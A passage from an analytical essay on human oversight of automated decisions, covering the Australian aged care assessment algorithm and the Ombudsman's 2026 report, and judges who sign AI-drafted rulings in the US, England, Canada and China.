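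| Way of counting | Changed | Total | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier figures, all finalised reviews | 24 | 181 | 13% |
| Later figures, including withdrawn and invalid requests | 132 | 541 | 24% |
| Later figures, confirmed or changed decisions only | 132 | 224 | 59% |

Neither figure is an error rate for the algorithm, although defenders of the system can quote the 13% and critics the 59%. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and some people with good cases never ask because they are ill or don't know why they received their level. A changed decision may also correct a badly completed form rather than a bad formula. If reviewers must apply the same rules, they may be unable to help someone whose form is accurate but whose level is too low.

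The department would learn more by drawing a random sample of completed assessments and asking clinicians who had not seen the levels to estimate each person's needs. At the hearing, officials could not even say how often delegates had challenged a result.

### The Ombudsman's report and the government's response

Complaints about the tool led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, to begin an investigation in April 2026, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Before he finished, the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock sponsored a bill that would let qualified assessors replace results that underestimated a person's needs or priority. Aged Care Insite explains that the bill would also require clearer decision notices and allow backdated reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025.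 By the time the bill passed the Senate against the government's opposition, Rae had promised some human oversight of contested results, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). The bill had stalled by August.

In June the government also corrected the system by changing the rules to give people with motor neurone disease priority access (Aged Care Insite, *Integrated Assessment Tool*). This is the kind of advance rule that Baum and Laux described. It treats everyone with the diagnosis alike, but it can't help people with equally serious illnesses that nobody thought to list.

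In a report published on 26 October 2026, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He thought a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent" (quoted in Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). This judgment concerns what people would have good reason to believe, so it is closer to Beetham's idea of legitimacy than to Weber's. Anderson also said the department did not understand, and might still not understand, key parts of the legal framework it had created.

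The department had publicised its trials and consultations, but Anderson found that these concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had not complied with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and opening them to review, the other on having a body to audit them. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) adds that he called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published more about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce the results from this information.

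According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the department had not verified whether all human assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the case for simply restoring the override, since a power to correct clinical mistakes is safer with people who can recognise them.

Anderson's ten recommendations included letting delegates substitute their own decision for a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. He also called for an independent review. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or estimate how often they were wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint in his report, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A single case can reveal a problem, but not how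 common it is. Anderson's findings on law, transparency and supervision are much firmer than any conclusion about the algorithm's accuracy.

The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its own narrower arrangement for complex cases, under which assessors would be able to refer a doubtful result to the department. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027. A Senate committee has since also called for overrides at the point of assessment.

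The new arrangement would at least let Priya refer exceptional cases to the department. How much it helped Joan would depend on how many cases the department accepted as exceptional and how quickly it decided them. Allegheny County's child protection workers also needed approval to depart from a mandatory label, but they often got it. If the aged care department accepted only a few referrals a year, assessors would probably stop making them.

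### What assessors have said

Assessors told Aged Care Insite that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. Front-line workers told HelloCare that it was opaque and left less room for their judgement. Rae told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm did not replace assessors, but workers disputed this in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt.

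These people are not a representative sample of the workforce, because reporters look for critics and an assessor who likes the tool has little reason to contact a reporter. Assessors who fear for their jobs may also keep quiet, so the press could be understating discontent as easily as exaggerating it.

The accounts show that some assessors object, but not how many have resigned. An assessor might also stay because she enjoys meeting people, has a mortgage, or believes a less careful colleague would replace her. Resignation rates before and after November 2025 would be more informative, particularly if compared with rates among assessors who work mainly on residential care, where overrides are still possible. Exit interviews would help too, if someone other than the employer conducted them.

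Like Ruth, Priya could evade the system by recording that Joan needs help with washing when Joan can manage slowly by herself. The department's monitoring of overrides would miss this. No evidence shows how often assessors do it. If older people's health had not changed, but the share of people with answers just severe enough for a higher level rose after the ban, that would suggest that some assessors do.

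### Judges who may change every word

A judge with an AI draft has all the authority that Priya and Tom lack. If she has 20 minutes for a draft that cites 15 cases, and needs four minutes to look up each one, she can check five. If one of the 15 is invented and she chooses at random, she has a one in three chance of finding it. She can improve her chances by starting with the cases that the outcome depends on. But an invented case can look just like a real one, and to find a wrong summary of the evidence she would have to read the evidence.

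Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed American federal judges about their use of AI and published the results in 2026. They invited about 500 randomly chosen judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, and about 22% used one weekly or daily.

Because the response rate was low, the true share of judges who have used AI could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of those who didn't reply had used it, to about 91%, if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but judges who use AI may have been keener to answer, or more reluctant to admit it. The survey is also weak evidence about judges signing AI drafts, because a judge who uses a program to find cases may still write every sentence of the ruling.

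The Los Angeles Superior Court has gone further by trying a drafting program with a small group of its civil judges. The program, from a company called Learned Hand, summarises the filings and prepares drafts for the judge to edit. California's civil judges often publish a tentative ruling before a hearing, so the losing side's lawyer can point out a mistake before the ruling becomes final. Joan, by contrast, receives her notice after the decision and usually has no lawyer.

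The court could use the pilot to measure how much judges decide for themselves. It could give some judges the draft immediately and others only after they had written down how they would rule. If the first group's rulings followed the drafts much more closely, the drafts were influencing the outcome as well as saving typing.

### Errors that reached a signed ruling

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers found serious errors in them. Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case contained quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi, on a state law about diversity programmes, named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against his chambers' rules, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI program.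 Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

The parties had good lawyers, who noticed the errors within a few weeks. Similar mistakes may survive where nobody can afford to check. They nearly did in a Georgia divorce case, where the trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer. The state's Court of Appeals cancelled it in 2025 because the order relied on cases that did not exist. The appeals court suspected that the lawyer had used AI but did not establish it.

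In the Georgia case the judge trusted a lawyer, as judges did long before AI. Many judges also rely on clerks for first drafts. But a judge who knows her clerk knows roughly which mistakes he makes, and can ask him why he left out an argument. An AI program's mistakes may be less familiar to her, and its explanation of a paragraph may be as unreliable as the paragraph.

We can't work out from these incidents how often AI drafts contain errors, because nobody knows how many correct drafts judges signed. The incidents also involved tools from 2025, and later tools may invent fewer cases. That would help litigants, but it might also make judges less careful, since someone who has checked 200 sound citations will find it hard to check the next one closely.

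### Rules that leave the judge responsible

Under judicial guidance first issued in December 2023, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for material produced in their name. They may use AI for tasks such as summarising but should not rely on it for legal analysis, and they generally do not have to disclose their preparatory work. Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge, disclosed in 2025 that he had used AI to summarise documents for a procedural decision. He said that he had checked the summaries and that the judgement was entirely his own.

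The Canadian Judicial Council oversees the judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. In its 2024 guidelines on AI, the Council says that judges alone are responsible for their decisions and must not delegate them to anyone or anything, including a clerk or a computer program.

The two texts emphasise different duties. If a judge signs a perfect AI draft without reading it, she can still accept responsibility for everything issued in her name, as the English guidance requires, but she has plainly broken the Canadian ban on delegation. English law doesn't allow a judge to hand over a decision either, so the practical difference is probably small. The harder problem in both places is proof, because an outsider can find a false citation but can rarely tell whether the judge thought about a correct one.

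Both texts put responsibility on the person who has the power to change the draft, which is fairer than making Tom answer for a level he can't alter. Whether it is fair to a particular judge depends on her workload. If a court gives her a drafting program and then doubles her caseload, she still has the authority to change drafts but loses much of the time she needs to do so.

### Chinese judges and similar cases

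Chinese courts have systems that check judges' decisions. Some compare a proposed judgment with earlier decisions in similar cases and warn the judge if it is unusual. In some courts the warning also goes to the judge's superiors. Like the Australian department, the courts want to stop people with similar cases from receiving very different results.

In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues found that the data behind these systems were incomplete and the algorithms often untested, and warned that the systems could reduce judges' authority. A system that relies on incomplete records may flag a judge for departing from normal practice when she has only departed from the cases the court happened to publish. If judges adjust their decisions to avoid flags, later versions of the system will learn from those decisions, and practice will look more uniform than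 judges' views are.

Accounts differ on how free judges are to ignore the systems. In 2022 Xu Jianfeng, then head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, described a system that required judges to explain in writing why they had rejected its recommendation. In December of that year the court stated in an opinion on AI that the technology may only assist judges, who remain responsible for decisions and may refuse its help. These official descriptions don't show what happens in an ordinary county court.

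Unlike Tom, a Chinese judge is allowed to depart from earlier cases, but she may have to justify it to someone with power over her career. Under a 2015 reform, she can also be held responsible for life for certain wrongly decided cases. She probably has more to fear from a mistake made in departing from earlier cases than from one made in following them, as the Polish job centre clerks apparently did. A study could test this by checking whether judges depart less often after a court introduces flags, and whether the change is smaller where only the judge sees the flags.

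### The six reasons again

Neither aged care assessors nor judges who sign AI drafts provide evidence about their motives comparable to Kentucky's bail records, so most of what follows is inferred from their rules and working conditions.

Delegates have to accept the algorithm's result, so their compliance doesn't show that they think it decides better than they would. Assessors could reveal their opinion by writing down a funding level before they run the algorithm. Judges usually choose whether to use AI, so those who keep using it presumably find it helpful. But a judge may use a draft because it is quicker, even if she thinks it is worse than her own work.

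Duty is a plausible reason for delegates to sign, because the law forbids them to do anything else, but fear of the monitoring would also lead them to sign. If parliament restored the override, delegates who had complied out of duty should start using it when they disagreed, while those who feared their employers might wait to see how the department reacted. A judge who signs a draft she hasn't checked can't be acting out of duty, since her duty is to check it.

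The need to keep their jobs may influence assessors, whose employers depend on government contracts, but no study has compared assessors who have secure jobs with those who don't. This need poorly explains why American federal judges sign AI drafts, because they have life tenure. Their clerks and interns lack that protection, and may be tempted to hide their use of AI if they are supposed to work without it.

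There is slightly more direct evidence that assessors value the work they have kept. Atkinson said that during the trials assessors told the department they valued the free-text fields, which the algorithm doesn't use but which help them write the support plan. Assessors also still conduct the interview. This fits Derber's bargain over technique and ends, though the complaints about handcuffs suggest that some assessors don't accept it. Judges may make a similar exchange when they hand over drafting to have more time for hearings and decisions, but that is a guess.

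Protection from blame probably explains less here than it did in Kentucky. Tom can truthfully tell Joan that he couldn't change her level, but the department keeps pointing publicly to what assessors enter. The English and Canadian rules give judges no protection from blame. Neals and Wingate attributed their errors partly to staff who had used AI, but only after the errors came to light, so their explanation can't show why anyone had used AI.

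Some assessors may stay because they think they can limit harm, by recording needs carefully or by telling clients how to ask for a review. A study could test this by comparing the clients of assessors who dislike the tool with those of assessors who like it, if employers assigned cases roughly at random. A judge might also argue that AI drafts reduce harm because a parent waiting for a custody ruling gets it sooner. That would be a reason to use the drafts, but not to sign them without checking.

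Shortage of time, which Lipsky emphasised, may do more than any of the six reasons to explain why judges sign AI drafts. A court could test this by giving a random group of judges fewer cases than their colleagues but the same drafting program, then inserting a few known errors into drafts that would not be issued. Workload was the problem if the judges with fewer cases caught many more of the errors, but extra time alone would not be enough if they caught no more.
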